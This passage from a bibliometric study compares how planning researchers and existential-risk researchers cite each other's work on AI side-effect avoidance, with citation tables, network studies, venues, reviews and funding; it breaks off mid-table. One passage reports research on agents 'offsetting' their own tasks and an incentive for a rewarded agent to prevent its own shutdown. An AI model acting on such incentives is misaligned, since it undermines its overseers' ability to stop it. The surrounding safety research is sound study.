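The final version of a paper is the right cut-off for what it could have cited, because authors add references until late. Krakovna and colleagues released the first version of their relative reachability paper in June 2018, a month before Zhang's group presented its querying method, but they discussed that method in their 2019 revision. Their 2020 paper on future tasks lists a paper by Turner's group as accepted at the same conference, so they were still editing the reference list that autumn. By then four planning papers were public: Zhang's from 2018 and 2020, and two from Saisubramanian's group from summer 2020, one on slack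 and one an overview.

### Existential-risk papers citing planning papers

The table separates engaged citations from passing ones. A dash means that the planning paper was not yet public.

| Citing paper | Zhang 2018 | Zhang 2020 | Saisubramanian 2020, slack | Saisubramanian 2020, overview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017 | – | – | – | – |
| Shah and colleagues, 2019 | Not cited | – | – | – |
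| Krakovna and colleagues, 2019 | Engaged | – | – | – |
| Turner and colleagues, 2019 | Engaged | – | – | – |
| Turner and colleagues, 2020 | Passing | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited |
| Krakovna and colleagues, 2020 | Engaged | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited |
| Lindner and colleagues, 2021 | Engaged | Engaged | Engaged | Engaged |

The last row is *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021), a review of impact measures. It cites both of the 2020 papers by Saisubramanian's group, which answers the open question of whether any paper on impact measures cites that group. It is also the hardest paper in the sample to place in either strand. Lindner worked at ETH Zurich, which is not a centre of either movement, and the review does not argue from catastrophic risk. It goes in the existential-risk strand because of its subject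 and because Lindner worked with three researchers from the Center for Human-Compatible AI that same year, extending Shah's method to simulated robots in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021). Without the review, the rate for citing planning papers falls from 8 of 15 to 4 of 11.

Armstrong and Levinstein had no side-effect papers from the planning strand to cite. Their 13 references, none later than 2015, are mostly about the dangers and control of advanced AI, with a few from statistics and philosophy. Older planning research existed. Amodei and colleagues had mentioned one example, Weld and Etzioni's 1994 proposal to formalize Asimov's first law, but none of the eight lists includes it.

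The engaged citations vary a good deal in depth. In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues described Zhang's method in one sentence. They discussed it together with Shah's method, which comes from their own strand, and objected that both rely on named features. This is some evidence that they judged the work by its content and not by who wrote it. In 2020 they repeated the description almost word for word, so the two citations probably rest on a single reading of the paper. That would also help explain why Zhang's second paper is missing from the list.

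Turner and colleagues cited Zhang's 2018 paper twice in 2019. They named it as an example of the side-effect avoidance that their own approach was supposed to cover, and objected that designers cannot be expected to specify every relevant constraint. A year later, Turner's second paper cited it only by a bracketed number, alongside two general works on constrained MDPs, in which an agent maximizes reward subject to limits. That paper has 24 references and omits Armstrong and Levinstein, whom Turner had cited in 2019. The short list left less room for both planning and existential-risk research, but reduced the coverage of planning research more.

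Lindner and colleagues made the most use of planning work. They described Zhang's two papers and Saisubramanian's slack method as alternatives to impact measures, and contrasted the scope of Saisubramanian's overview with their own. They then proposed combining querying with impact measures, so that an agent could treat a high impact penalty as a sign that it should ask its designer for feedback. In the example of the tool on the table, a robot that measured relative reachability would ask before throwing the tool away, because that option has a high penalty.

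Lindner and colleagues gave less attention to slack. Their review has a section on how hard it is to choose the weight of an impact penalty. The range of useful weights can be very small, so a designer who lowers the weight step by step may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that causes damage. Slack removes the weight, and the review summarizes the method a few pages earlier, but it doesn't mention slack again in this section, where it would have helped.

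### Citations within the existential-risk strand

The next table applies the same rule to the strand's papers. "Own" marks a paper that shares an author with the citing paper or is an earlier version of it.

| Citing paper | Armstrong 2017 | Leike 2017 | Krakovna 2018 | Shah 2019 | Turner 2019 | Turner 2020 | Krakovna 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, 2019 | Yes | No | Yes | Own | – | – | – |
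| Krakovna and colleagues, 2019 | Yes | Own | Own | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Turner and colleagues, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Own | – | – |
| Turner and colleagues, 2020 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Own | Own | – |
| Krakovna and colleagues, 2020 | Yes | Own | Own | Yes | Yes | Yes | Own |
| Lindner and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Together the two tables give these rates:

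| Citations by existential-risk authors | Cited | Available | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of their own strand | 22 | 25 | 88% |
| Of the planning strand | 8 | 15 | 53% |
| Of Zhang 2018 only | 5 | 6 | 83% |
| Of the three planning papers from 2020 | 3 | 9 | 33% |
| Of the planning strand, without Lindner's review | 4 | 11 | 36% |

Existential-risk researchers cited Zhang's 2018 paper about as reliably as they cited each other, so the claim that they ignored planning work is wrong about that paper. The claim is much closer to the truth for the planning papers of 2020. All three citations of those papers come from Lindner's review, and the two papers that Turner's and Krakovna's groups published late that year cite none of them.

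Citation rates also don't show differences in what a citation led to. Within the strand, authors argued with each other across several papers. Turner's group introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Krakovna's group adopted a variant of it in 2019, then found a case in 2020 that it handles badly. An agent has to leave the house to go shopping, and the wind will break a vase if the front door stays open. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent once, for opening the door, because the simulated future then contains a broken vase. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty and the agent has no reason to close it. A baseline in which the agent never acted would give it a reason, because the vase stays whole in that case.

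Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended going back to the older baseline. This brings back offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own task after collecting the reward, and they proposed to prevent that by rewarding every state in which the task is complete. Lindner and colleagues then raised three objections:

- A reward high enough to stop offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent ignore side effects that come after the task.
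- Many tasks have no distinct state in which they are complete.
- An agent that goes on earning reward after finishing has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown.

They suggested that the agent should undo the steps it took to complete the task, such as opening a door, but not the consequences of the task itself.

Nothing in the seven lists leads to an exchange like this with a planning author. Krakovna's and Turner's groups each raised an objection to querying, but neither tested it in an experiment. Turner and colleagues did test relative reachability in all five of their gridworlds. Shah and colleagues compared it with their own method in theirs, where it protected a vase and a toy train but did not carry out unstated tasks such as picking apples. There was a practical reason to test relative reachability and not querying, since a querying agent needs someone to answer its questions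 and most gridworld tests have nobody to do that.

These numbers are all so small that two more citations would have raised the planning rate from 53% to 67%. The pairs are also not independent, because a group that copies a paragraph from its last paper copies the citations with it. The sample is hand-picked from the best-known papers on impact measures, whose authors may have known the literature better than most. It ends in 2021, so it doesn't cover citation practice since then.

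The citation rate depends even more on how the Michigan group is classified than on chance. If the group were counted in the existential-risk strand, only Saisubramanian's two papers would remain on the planning side, and the rate would drop to 2 of 6, with both citations coming from Lindner's review. Turner and Krakovna would then have cited no planning research on side effects.

### Planning papers citing existential-risk papers

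*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) has the only planning reference list in the sample. It cites two of the five side-effect papers then available from the existential-risk strand: the DeepMind gridworlds and Turner's 2019 paper. It cites both in a single sentence, alongside Amodei and colleagues, only to note that the literature has explored the problem. It does not cite relative reachability, Shah's paper, or Armstrong and Levinstein. The citation rate is 40%, with no engaged citations. One list is weak evidence about a whole strand, and there is no rate within the strand to compare it with, because the only earlier planning paper was by the same group.

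The most interesting omission is Shah's paper. In the problem that Zhang and colleagues studied in 2020, the robot starts without a plan it knows is safe. It asks the user about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. It tries to ask as few questions as possible, so it needs the probability that the user will permit each change. Suppose one route to a switch changes features 1 and 2, and another changes features 1 and 3. The user permits a change to feature 1 with probability 0.9 and to each of the others with probability 0.1. The robot needs 2.71 questions on average if it asks about feature 1 first, but only 2.09 if it starts with feature 2, because it usually finds out sooner that both routes are forbidden.

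Zhang and colleagues took these probabilities as given. Shah and colleagues inferred what people care about from the state in which they had left a room. They even described a version of their algorithm that produces a probability distribution over people's preferences, although they found it noisy and slow. Zhang and colleagues cited another paper that Shah had co-written, a 2018 workshop paper, to support the assumption that a robot has prior beliefs about its user's preferences.

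The same thing happened in the other direction. Towards the end of their paper, Shah and colleagues suggested that a robot might ask the user what to do when the preferences it has inferred conflict with its instructions. They cited a 2017 paper on inverse reinforcement learning that Singh had co-written, but not the paper in which Singh and two colleagues had worked out which questions about side effects a robot should ask. Each group knew the other well enough to cite it but missed the paper closest to its own topic, probably because people tend to know particular papers by a colleague elsewhere and don't keep up with the rest.

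Saisubramanian's group and Alizadeh Alamdari's group, also in planning, engaged more closely with existential-risk research than Zhang's group did. Both tested their methods against adapted versions of Krakovna's. Nothing in the seven existential-risk lists shows as much use of planning research. These examples suggest that if either group of researchers neglected the other's methods, it was the existential-risk researchers.

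### How much timing explains

Part of that imbalance comes from the order in which the papers appeared. There are seven main side-effect papers up to 2022 in the planning strand and eight in the existential-risk strand, which makes 56 possible cross-strand pairs. The planning paper is from a later year in 38 of these pairs, the existential-risk paper is from a later year in 9, and both are from the same year in the other 9. If papers in each strand had cited exactly half of the other strand's work from earlier years, the planning papers would contain 19 such citations and the existential-risk papers four or five. Someone who only counted citations would conclude that planning researchers paid attention to the other strand and existential-risk researchers ignored it, even though both groups cited earlier work at the same rate.

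Klassen and colleagues could not have appeared in any of the seven lists, because their paper on STRIPS came out in 2022. The first paper by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues and Saisubramanian's journal article also came out too late to be cited. The planning strand was producing most of its work just as its most likely readers in the existential-risk strand moved to other problems, and few people in that strand were still writing about side effects. Krakovna's and Turner's groups published their last papers on the subject in the sample at the end of 2020, and Turner's 2022 dissertation was mainly about power-seeking. That dissertation is involved in 5 of the 9 pairs in which an existential-risk author came later.

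Timing is a weaker excuse for the gaps of 2020. Zhang's second paper had been public since February of that year, and Saisubramanian's two since the summer. Those few months would be a fair reason for missing a paper from another field, except that existential-risk authors often cited each other faster. Krakovna and colleagues cited Turner's second paper in the year it appeared. Shah and colleagues cited a forum post in which Turner had set out an early form of AUP, and recorded last opening it on 26 September 2018, about five months before Turner's paper was public. They did not cite Zhang's first paper, which had come out at a major conference two months before that date.

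The acknowledgements suggest why these researchers learned of each other's work so quickly. Krakovna and colleagues thanked Turner, Shah and Armstrong in both 2019 and 2020. Turner and colleagues thanked Krakovna in 2019, and Krakovna, Shah and Armstrong in 2020. They had often read each other's papers before publication. None of the four papers' acknowledgements names anyone who wrote a planning paper on side effects. The researchers had to find planning papers by searching the literature, and a search in 2018 or 2019 would have turned up Zhang's first paper but nothing later.

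## Large-scale studies of citation and co-authorship

In the sample of reference lists, existential-risk researchers cited 88% of the available side-effect papers from their own strand and 53% of those from the planning strand. Whether this gap is unusual depends on how often neighbouring groups of researchers normally cite each other. Three large studies have mapped research on AI safety, but none isolates research on side effects, so they cannot show whether the gap is unusual. Other studies have measured citation between whole fields of AI.

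### Homophily and its baseline

Homophily is the tendency of people to work with members of their own group. The simplest measure of it is the share of links between researchers, such as co-authored papers, that stay within a group. That share can mislead because it also depends on how large the groups are.

Suppose 80 researchers study safety and 20 study ethics, and they pair up at random to write papers. The chance that both members of a pair study safety is 0.8², or 64%, and the chance that both study ethics is 0.2², or 4%. So 68% of pairs fall within one group, even though nobody prefers their own. Safety researchers find 80% of their partners in their own group and ethics researchers only 20%, which could make the larger group look insular and the smaller one open-minded.

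Dividing the observed number of links between groups by the number expected at random corrects for this. If 83% of pairs fell within a group, 17% would cross between groups, compared with 32% at random, a ratio of 0.53. With two groups of 50, 50% of random pairs would cross, and the ratio would be 0.34. The same 83% therefore indicates greater separation when the groups are equal in size.

### Three studies of AI safety research

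In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied the divide between AI safety, which they associate with control and existential risk, and AI ethics, which they associate with present harms such as biased algorithms. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords, and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442 papers. They scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list, and scored each author based on their papers.

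They then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Of the links among the remaining 4,564 authors, 83.1% were within safety or within ethics. The share that stayed within the field was 73.5% for links that included a safety author and 68.2% for links that included an ethics author.

These percentages are consistent with about 47 of every 100 links joining two safety authors, 36 joining two ethics authors and 17 joining one of each. Safety authors would then make up 55% of the link ends, so random pairing would put about 51% of links (0.55² + 0.45²) within a group and 49% between groups. Links between the groups were therefore about a third as common as chance would predict.

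Some of this separation comes from the labelling, though. Co-authors share at least one paper, which counts towards both of their scores, so someone who has written only safety papers cannot have co-authored with someone who has written only ethics papers. Every link across the divide must therefore involve someone with a mixed record, as 51% of the authors in the network had, and the result depends on how Roytburg and Miller assigned those people to a side. They compared the network with versions in which they had shuffled the labels at random, but shuffling also removes the effect of shared papers, so the comparison cannot separate that effect from a real preference for co-authors on the same side.

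Roytburg and Miller's abstract also states that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. The table behind this counts authors, not papers, and it measures how many of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics authors they appear on. The best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of those chains. The figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, and 77.0% when they rewired the links at random but kept each author's number of links the same. Most of the concentration would appear in any network where a few people have many co-authors, so it is weak evidence that contact between safety and ethics is especially fragile.

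The distances between authors suggest a milder divide than the 83% figure does. A chain of at most five links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. Such chains connected an even smaller share, 15.0%, of pairs in which both authors worked on ethics.

A more basic limitation for side-effect research is that the study would count both the planning and existential-risk strands as safety. It also starts in 2020, after five of the eight main existential-risk papers had appeared. It includes AAAI, a large general AI conference that publishes some planning research, but omits IJCAI, a similar conference, AAMAS, the multi-agent systems conference, and ICAPS, the specialist planning conference. Because its corpus comes mostly from machine-learning and language conferences, it leaves out most planning papers.

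Roytburg and Miller chose to measure co-authorship rather than citation because a citation can mean very little, whereas people who write a paper together have certainly worked together. They acknowledge that co-authorship measures social separation and can miss intellectual influence. In side-effect research, it would miss nearly all the connections of interest. A co-authorship network of the main papers would show no direct link between Krakovna's and Turner's groups, despite their long exchange about baselines, and none between Turner's and Zhang's, whose only contact was a few citations.

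Toner and Acharya did use citations. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), they worked with a map of science from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. The map sorts publications into clusters according to who cites whom. They searched it for keywords on three topics:

- robustness, or whether a system keeps working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions
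- interpretability, or how to understand what happens inside a model
- reward learning, in which a system learns its objective from people

The search found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. Toner and Acharya read titles from each and kept 13, then read a random sample of abstracts and dropped any cluster in which fewer than 40% of papers were relevant. Eight clusters remained, containing 15,197 papers. The largest, with 4,406, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

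No cluster was about side effects, but this doesn't show that the research was scattered. The keywords included "safe exploration" and "corrigibility" but no terms for side effects or impact. The smallest of the eight clusters had 435 papers, and the two side-effect strands together have 15 main papers, so one cluster could contain both without being identified as a side-effects cluster. Toner and Acharya also did not report how often papers in one cluster cited papers in another.

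*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that both strands start from, was in a separate cluster of 1,268 papers about the future of AI. It was the second most cited work there, after Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near*. Planning researchers who cited Amodei and colleagues for the vase example were a small part of the paper's readership, so on a map this coarse, the general debate about AI risk determines its position.

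The third study is a co-authorship network of 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. A group of social science PhD students put it online and asked for corrections. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95% of the authors are connected to one another, directly or through chains of co-authors. Fewer than 10% have had more than one affiliation, but they are heavily overrepresented among those who most often lie on the shortest paths between other authors.

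The students also calculated assortativity, which measures homophily relative to chance. It is 0 when links are independent of group membership and 1 when every link stays within a group. For links between institutions it was 0.087, so universities, companies and non-profits worked with each other almost as often as chance would predict.

That picture is much more open than Roytburg and Miller's, but the two studies differ in the groups they cover and in how papers were chosen. The students wanted the works that practitioners regard as the canon, and took them from landmark papers, searches of the forum LessWrong, and reading lists such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI's. This collection probably leaves out work the community overlooked, so it cannot show whether that work included planning papers.

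### Citation between neighbouring fields

Studies of whole fields give a better idea of how large a normal citation gap is. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) covers 32,559 papers on language, computer vision and machine learning. The machine-learning papers come from NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. The study compares the number of citations from one field to another with the number expected if authors chose papers at random from the whole collection. Between 2022 and 2024, papers in each field cited their own field about twice as often as expected. Machine-learning papers cited vision papers at 0.65 times the expected rate and language papers at 0.38 times.

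Dividing a field's ratio for itself by its ratio for another field shows how many times as likely its authors were to cite a paper of their own. The same can be done, roughly, with the citation rates for side-effect papers:

| Citing authors | Other group | Times as likely to cite their own group |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Machine learning | 1.9 |
| Machine learning | Vision | 3.5 |
| Machine learning | Language | 5.9 |
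| Vision | Language | 19 |
| Existential-risk strand | Planning strand | 1.7 |
| Existential-risk strand | Planning papers of 2020 only | 2.6 |
| Existential-risk strand, without Lindner's review | Planning strand | 2.4 |

By this standard the side-effect gap of 1.7 is small, narrower than any of the gaps between fields in the table. For the neglected papers of 2020 alone it is 2.6, which is wider than the gap when vision authors cite machine learning but narrower than the other three. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the side-effect rates exclude citations of an author's own earlier work and the field-wide figures apparently include them, which widens the gaps between fields.

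A stronger reason not to take much comfort from the table is that it compares fields that study different subjects. Most vision papers have no reason to cite a paper on translation. The side-effect papers were all about one problem, so the figure for them should be close to 1 if authors cited whatever was relevant. Gaps between fields reflect both researchers' tendency to stay within their own literature and real differences in subject.

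### Planning and machine learning

If planning and machine-learning researchers rarely cite each other on any topic, the gap in side-effect research needs no special explanation. There seems to be no study that measures this directly. The closest is by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, who analysed 106,622 papers from 13 conferences between 2000 and 2024. They divided them into five subfields, one of which consists of AAAI and IJCAI and another of the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The expected number of citations from subfield i to subfield j is

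E = (Nᵢ/N) · (Nⱼ/N) · C

where Nᵢ and Nⱼ are the numbers of papers in the two subfields, N is the total number of papers and C the total number of citations. AAAI and IJCAI have 24,248 papers and the machine-learning conferences 23,135, so about 4.9% of all citations should run from the former to the latter.

AAAI and IJCAI exchanged citations with the other subfields at about 0.2 to 0.6 times the expected rate, and machine-learning papers cited every other subfield at 0.3 times the expected rate or less. Only citations from vision to machine learning exceeded the expected rate, at 1.1 times.

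The formula corrects for the number of papers but not for how often people cite them, so this apparent general gap may partly reflect popularity. Eickhoff (2023), in *Impact Factors for Computer Science Conferences*, reports that papers from AAAI and IJCAI in 2020 and 2021 received an average of about 13 citations each during 2022, compared with about 29 for papers from the three machine-learning conferences. If all authors cited papers from these five conferences in proportion to their popularity, with no preference for their own conferences, the ratio for citations to AAAI and IJCAI would still be only about 0.56, even in AAAI and IJCAI papers. Li and colleagues found that the ratio for citations within AAAI and IJCAI fell from 2.0 to 0.4 over the period, which can hardly mean that the subfield is cut off from itself. The machine-learning figure of 0.3 is low enough that popularity probably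 doesn't explain all of it.

AAAI and IJCAI papers are also a poor proxy for planning research. Of the five most-cited papers from these conferences, four are on images and one is on time series. In *Who Cites Whom and Who Cites What in AI Planning*, Steinegger (2021) collected 1,442 planning papers from 2003 to 2020. About 1,000 came from ICAPS and roughly 440 from IJCAI. By comparison, IJCAI published 1,178 papers on all subjects in 2020 and 2021 alone. Steinegger analysed citations to compare theoretical and practical planning research, and found the practical side small but well connected.

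Any future measurement would have to account for the very large difference in size between the two fields. Eickhoff counted 89 papers at ICAPS in 2020 and 2021, and 8,099 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. If authors from these four conferences paired at random, about 98% of pairs would be either two ICAPS authors or two machine-learning authors. A machine-learning author who picked papers at random would cite ICAPS once in 92 citations, or once in about 620 if they picked papers by popularity. Most machine-learning papers could therefore cite no planning research even if their authors had no bias against it.

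A general gap would not fully explain the pattern in side-effect research, because a habit of ignoring planning research should have affected Zhang's 2018 paper as much as the 2020 papers.

### Papers on a single problem

Side-effect research lacks a study that covers every paper on the problem, sorts the papers by group and tests whether citations follow the groups. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), a survey of methods for finding insights in tables of data, uses this design for its own subject. It covers 181 works and argues that researchers group themselves by the name they give their task, so people who build similar systems under different names often don't know of each other. To test this, it labels each work with the task name used in that work and checks whether works cite others with the same label more often than those with different labels.

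Citation counts depend heavily on the source of the data. Software that read the reference lists directly found 959 citations among the surveyed works, and two databases added another 40. Semantic Scholar alone contained 809 of these citations, while OpenAlex contained only 109. Li and colleagues used OpenAlex, so their ratios may be based on very incomplete data, although OpenAlex's coverage could be better for papers from large conferences.

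The 999 citations link about 6% of the 16,290 possible pairs of works. By comparison, a rate of 53% between two strands is very high. Much of the difference must come from selection, since the survey's 181 works include many obscure ones, while the side-effect sample contains mainly well-known papers. Still, the comparison suggests that the 88% rate within the existential-risk strand is more unusual than the 53%. Part of the gap between those two rates may be because a small circle of researchers followed each other's work exceptionally closely, rather than because they paid unusually little attention to planning.

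## Conferences, peer review, affiliations and funding

Researchers who read each other's drafts cite each other quickly, and whose drafts they read depends partly on where they publish, where they work and who funds them. Existential-risk researchers went to the main programmes of machine-learning conferences and planning researchers to those of general AI conferences, so they seldom met there. This is the simplest institutional explanation for the citation gap, but it covers only part of their contact, because members of both groups also spoke at the same workshops and some had ties to the same research centre.

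### Where the papers appeared

A big AI conference has a main track, where reviewers reject most submissions, and workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single topic. NeurIPS and ICLR are the machine-learning conferences in the table. AIES is a smaller conference on AI, ethics and society, which the organisation behind AAAI runs with the ACM, a computing society.

| Paper | Strand | Main publication | Other appearances |
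|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2018 | Planning | IJCAI 2018 | NeurIPS 2017 workshop; AAMAS 2018 (short version) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | Planning | AAAI 2020 | – |
| Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2020, slack | Planning | IJCAI 2020 | AAMAS 2020 (short version) |
| Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2020, overview | Planning | AI Magazine | Preprint |
| Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, 2021 | Planning | AAMAS 2022 (extended) | NeurIPS 2021 workshop |
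| Klassen and colleagues, 2022 | Planning | AAAI 2022 | IJCAI 2021 workshop |
| Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2022 | Planning | Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research | – |
| Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017 | Existential risk | Preprint only | – |
| Leike and colleagues, 2017 | Existential risk | Preprint only | – |
| Krakovna and colleagues, 2018 | Existential risk | IJCAI 2019 workshop | Preprint |
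| Shah and colleagues, 2019 | Existential risk | ICLR 2019 | – |
| Turner and colleagues, 2019 | Existential risk | AIES 2020 | IJCAI 2019 workshop |
| Turner and colleagues, 2020 | Existential risk | NeurIPS 2020 | – |
| Krakovna and colleagues, 2020 | Existential risk | NeurIPS 2020 | – |
| Turner, 2022 | Existential risk | Dissertation | – |

Among the five large conferences, no planning paper on the list appeared in the main track of NeurIPS or ICLR, and no existential-risk paper appeared in the main track of AAAI, IJCAI or AAMAS. But only three of the eight existential-risk papers appeared in a machine-learning main track, so this separation is based on very few cases.

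The papers probably appeared at different conferences partly because they used different methods. Both existential-risk papers at NeurIPS in 2020 replaced exact calculations with neural networks. Krakovna and colleagues, for example, tested an agent that collects coins and can get boxes stuck against walls along the way. With three boxes, the exact version of their method ran out of memory. A small network that approximated it reduced average side effects from 3 to about 1 per episode. A result like this suits a machine-learning conference, while a translation into STRIPS, such as Klassen's, suits AAAI.

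The planning strand's conferences were general ones, and none of its seven papers appeared at ICAPS, the specialist planning conference. The Toronto group did present *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* at an ICAPS workshop in 2022. The paper considers plans whose side effects an inaccurate model fails to predict. It quotes Krakovna's 2020 paper on why side effects matter, so the group was introducing planning specialists to work from NeurIPS.

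Existential-risk researchers also knew the planning strand's conferences, because they had published there on other subjects. Turner and colleagues' 2019 paper cites several examples. Krakovna, Orseau and Legg, who later wrote the relative reachability paper with others, had a paper on corrupted rewards at IJCAI in 2017, a year before Zhang's paper appeared there. Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute co-wrote a paper on human oversight of learning agents that appeared at AAMAS 2018. *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), a short version of the querying work, appeared at the same conference.

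Researchers who publish at a conference don't necessarily read the rest of its proceedings, and they are more likely to hear about unfamiliar work from a talk. The conference schedule made that harder in 2020. Saisubramanian's slack paper was online from the summer and won a distinguished paper award, but IJCAI 2020 did not meet until January 2021, when the NeurIPS papers by Turner's and Krakovna's groups were already out.

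### Workshops where the groups met

NeurIPS's *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* was a workshop in December 2017 on building systems that reliably do what their users intend. Singh (2017), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, presented the Michigan group's method there, seven months before the paper came out. The NeurIPS schedule allowed half an hour for the talk. The organisers included three people who wrote about side effects themselves:

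- Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*
- Dylan Hadfield-Menell, later a co-author of Turner's first AUP paper
- Anca Dragan, later a co-author of Shah's paper

Turner and Hadfield-Menell discussed the querying method in their paper. Shah and Dragan did not cite it in theirs, although it addresses the same problem and was presented at a workshop they organised.

The second meeting was in Macao in August 2019, at an IJCAI workshop on AI safety. The computer-science bibliography dblp, in its entry *AISafety@IJCAI 2019*, lists relative reachability and AUP in the same session, along with a paper on corrupted rewards by David Lindner and others. Lindner later led the review that cites more planning work than any other existential-risk paper in the sample. Durfee and Singh, who wrote the querying papers with a third researcher, had a poster at the workshop with another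 colleague. It was about maintenance commitments, in which one agent promises to keep a condition true because another depends on it. This is close to the side-effect problem, except that the agents agree in advance on what to protect.

Another poster presented empathic deep Q-learning, a method that makes an agent take another agent's rewards into account. Turner and colleagues cited that work a year later in their SafeLife paper. People tend to learn about small papers like this at workshops, though Turner and colleagues may have found it some other way.

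The Macao workshop also gave relative reachability its only formal publication. Klassen and colleagues and Saisubramanian's overview both cite the IJCAI workshop paper, while Krakovna's group continued to cite the preprint. Planning researchers may simply have looked for a published version to cite, but the workshop at least put the method where they would normally look.

Presenting a paper at a workshop in the other field probably helped it get noticed there, but was neither necessary nor sufficient. Most existential-risk authors cited Zhang's 2018 paper, which Singh had presented at a machine-learning workshop, but not the three planning papers of 2020, which had no such presentation that year. However, the 2018 paper had also been available for longer, and Lindner found the later papers even though they had not been presented at a machine-learning conference. Planning researchers used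 Krakovna's 2020 paper even though it had appeared only at NeurIPS.

### What the NeurIPS reviewers asked for

NeurIPS publishes the reviews of papers it accepts. None of the five reviewers of the SafeLife paper by Turner and colleagues named a planning paper on side effects.

The first reviewer was the most enthusiastic, calling the paper ground-breaking and writing that "very little work has been done on side-effects". Only seven or eight of the main papers from planning and existential-risk research were public when Turner and colleagues released the paper in June 2020, so even a reviewer who had read them all, including the planning papers, could have written this.

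The fifth reviewer asked for more coverage of safe reinforcement learning, the study of agents that have to respect safety limits while they learn or act. The reviewer named a 2019 benchmark study by Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei, and one of the methods it tested, constrained policy optimization. The published paper cites both. The reviewer also objected that the submission limited safe reinforcement learning to training, and the published version describes it as covering the behaviour of the trained agent. The request led Turner and colleagues to more machine-learning work, some of it by people already close to existential-risk research, including Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

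Other requests also had an effect. The first reviewer suggested a second learning algorithm, and the published paper includes one. The third was willing to see the theory moved to an appendix, and it was. Turner and colleagues did not add the comparison with reachability that the first reviewer requested, but their other changes suggest that they would have cited another planning paper if a reviewer had named one.

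They were also cutting their reference list at the time. The reviewers refer to the first AUP paper as number 25 and to SafeLife as number 27. In the published list, which is alphabetical, these are numbers 22 and 23, even though Ray's paper was added. If the submitted list was also alphabetical, at least five references listed before SafeLife must have been removed.

Four of the five reviewers complained about how the paper treated the work it did cite. One compared the section to a laundry list, and others wanted to know how each earlier paper related to the new one. In effect, they wanted the paper to engage with the work it cited, but the published version still mentions Zhang's 2018 paper only in passing.

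One set of reviews is enough to show that reviewing sometimes changes a reference list, though in this case it added no planning research. Whether NeurIPS reviewers knew less about planning than reviewers elsewhere can't be determined from these reviews, because AAAI and IJCAI keep theirs confidential. The reviewers also had few planning papers to suggest, since those of 2020 were new or just appearing. One reviewer said they were not an expert in the area. The others may have known the planning papers and thought them unimportant for an experiment on neural-network agents.

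### Shared centres and colleagues

Satinder Singh of Michigan is the clearest link between planning research and existential-risk research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on global catastrophic risks, gave Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Open Philanthropy's announcement (2016) lists seven co-investigators and collaborators under the centre's leader, Stuart Russell. One of the two at Michigan was Singh, listed under his full name, Satinder Singh Baveja.

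Zhang and colleagues' 2018 paper cites two papers that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell wrote with others, one on inferring what a designer meant by a reward function and the other on whether robots should be obedient. The Michigan group was therefore reading the Berkeley group's work on related problems before most of the side-effect papers existed.

This makes the omission in Shah's 2019 paper hard to explain by a lack of professional ties. Pieter Abbeel and Dragan, two of its five authors, were on the same list of collaborators as Singh, and Dragan had helped to organise the workshop where Singh spoke. Krakovna, by contrast, worked at DeepMind and described the querying method in two papers. In the introduction to a podcast interview about Krakovna's side-effect research, Filan (2021) mentions that she also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential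 risk. The institute had given Russell about $340,000, which connects her to the Berkeley centre too, though much more loosely than Dragan.

Oregon State University also links the two lines of research. Prasad Tadepalli, a professor there, co-wrote both of Turner's AUP papers. Saisubramanian later joined the university and worked with Rustagi on side effects in teams of robots, citing Krakovna's 2020 paper. This overlap came too late to affect what Turner's group cited in 2019 and 2020, when Saisubramanian was still in Massachusetts.

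Microsoft Research connects two of the three planning groups. It employed Ece Kamar, who co-wrote Saisubramanian's papers, and it helped to fund Klassen's. The Massachusetts group seems to have had no similar link to any existential-risk group before 2021, so it was probably the hardest of the three for existential-risk researchers to hear about through colleagues.

### Who paid for the research

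The funding follows the division between the strands only loosely:

| Paper | Strand | Funders |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2018 | Planning | US Air Force Office of Scientific Research; Open Philanthropy, through the Center for Human-Compatible AI |
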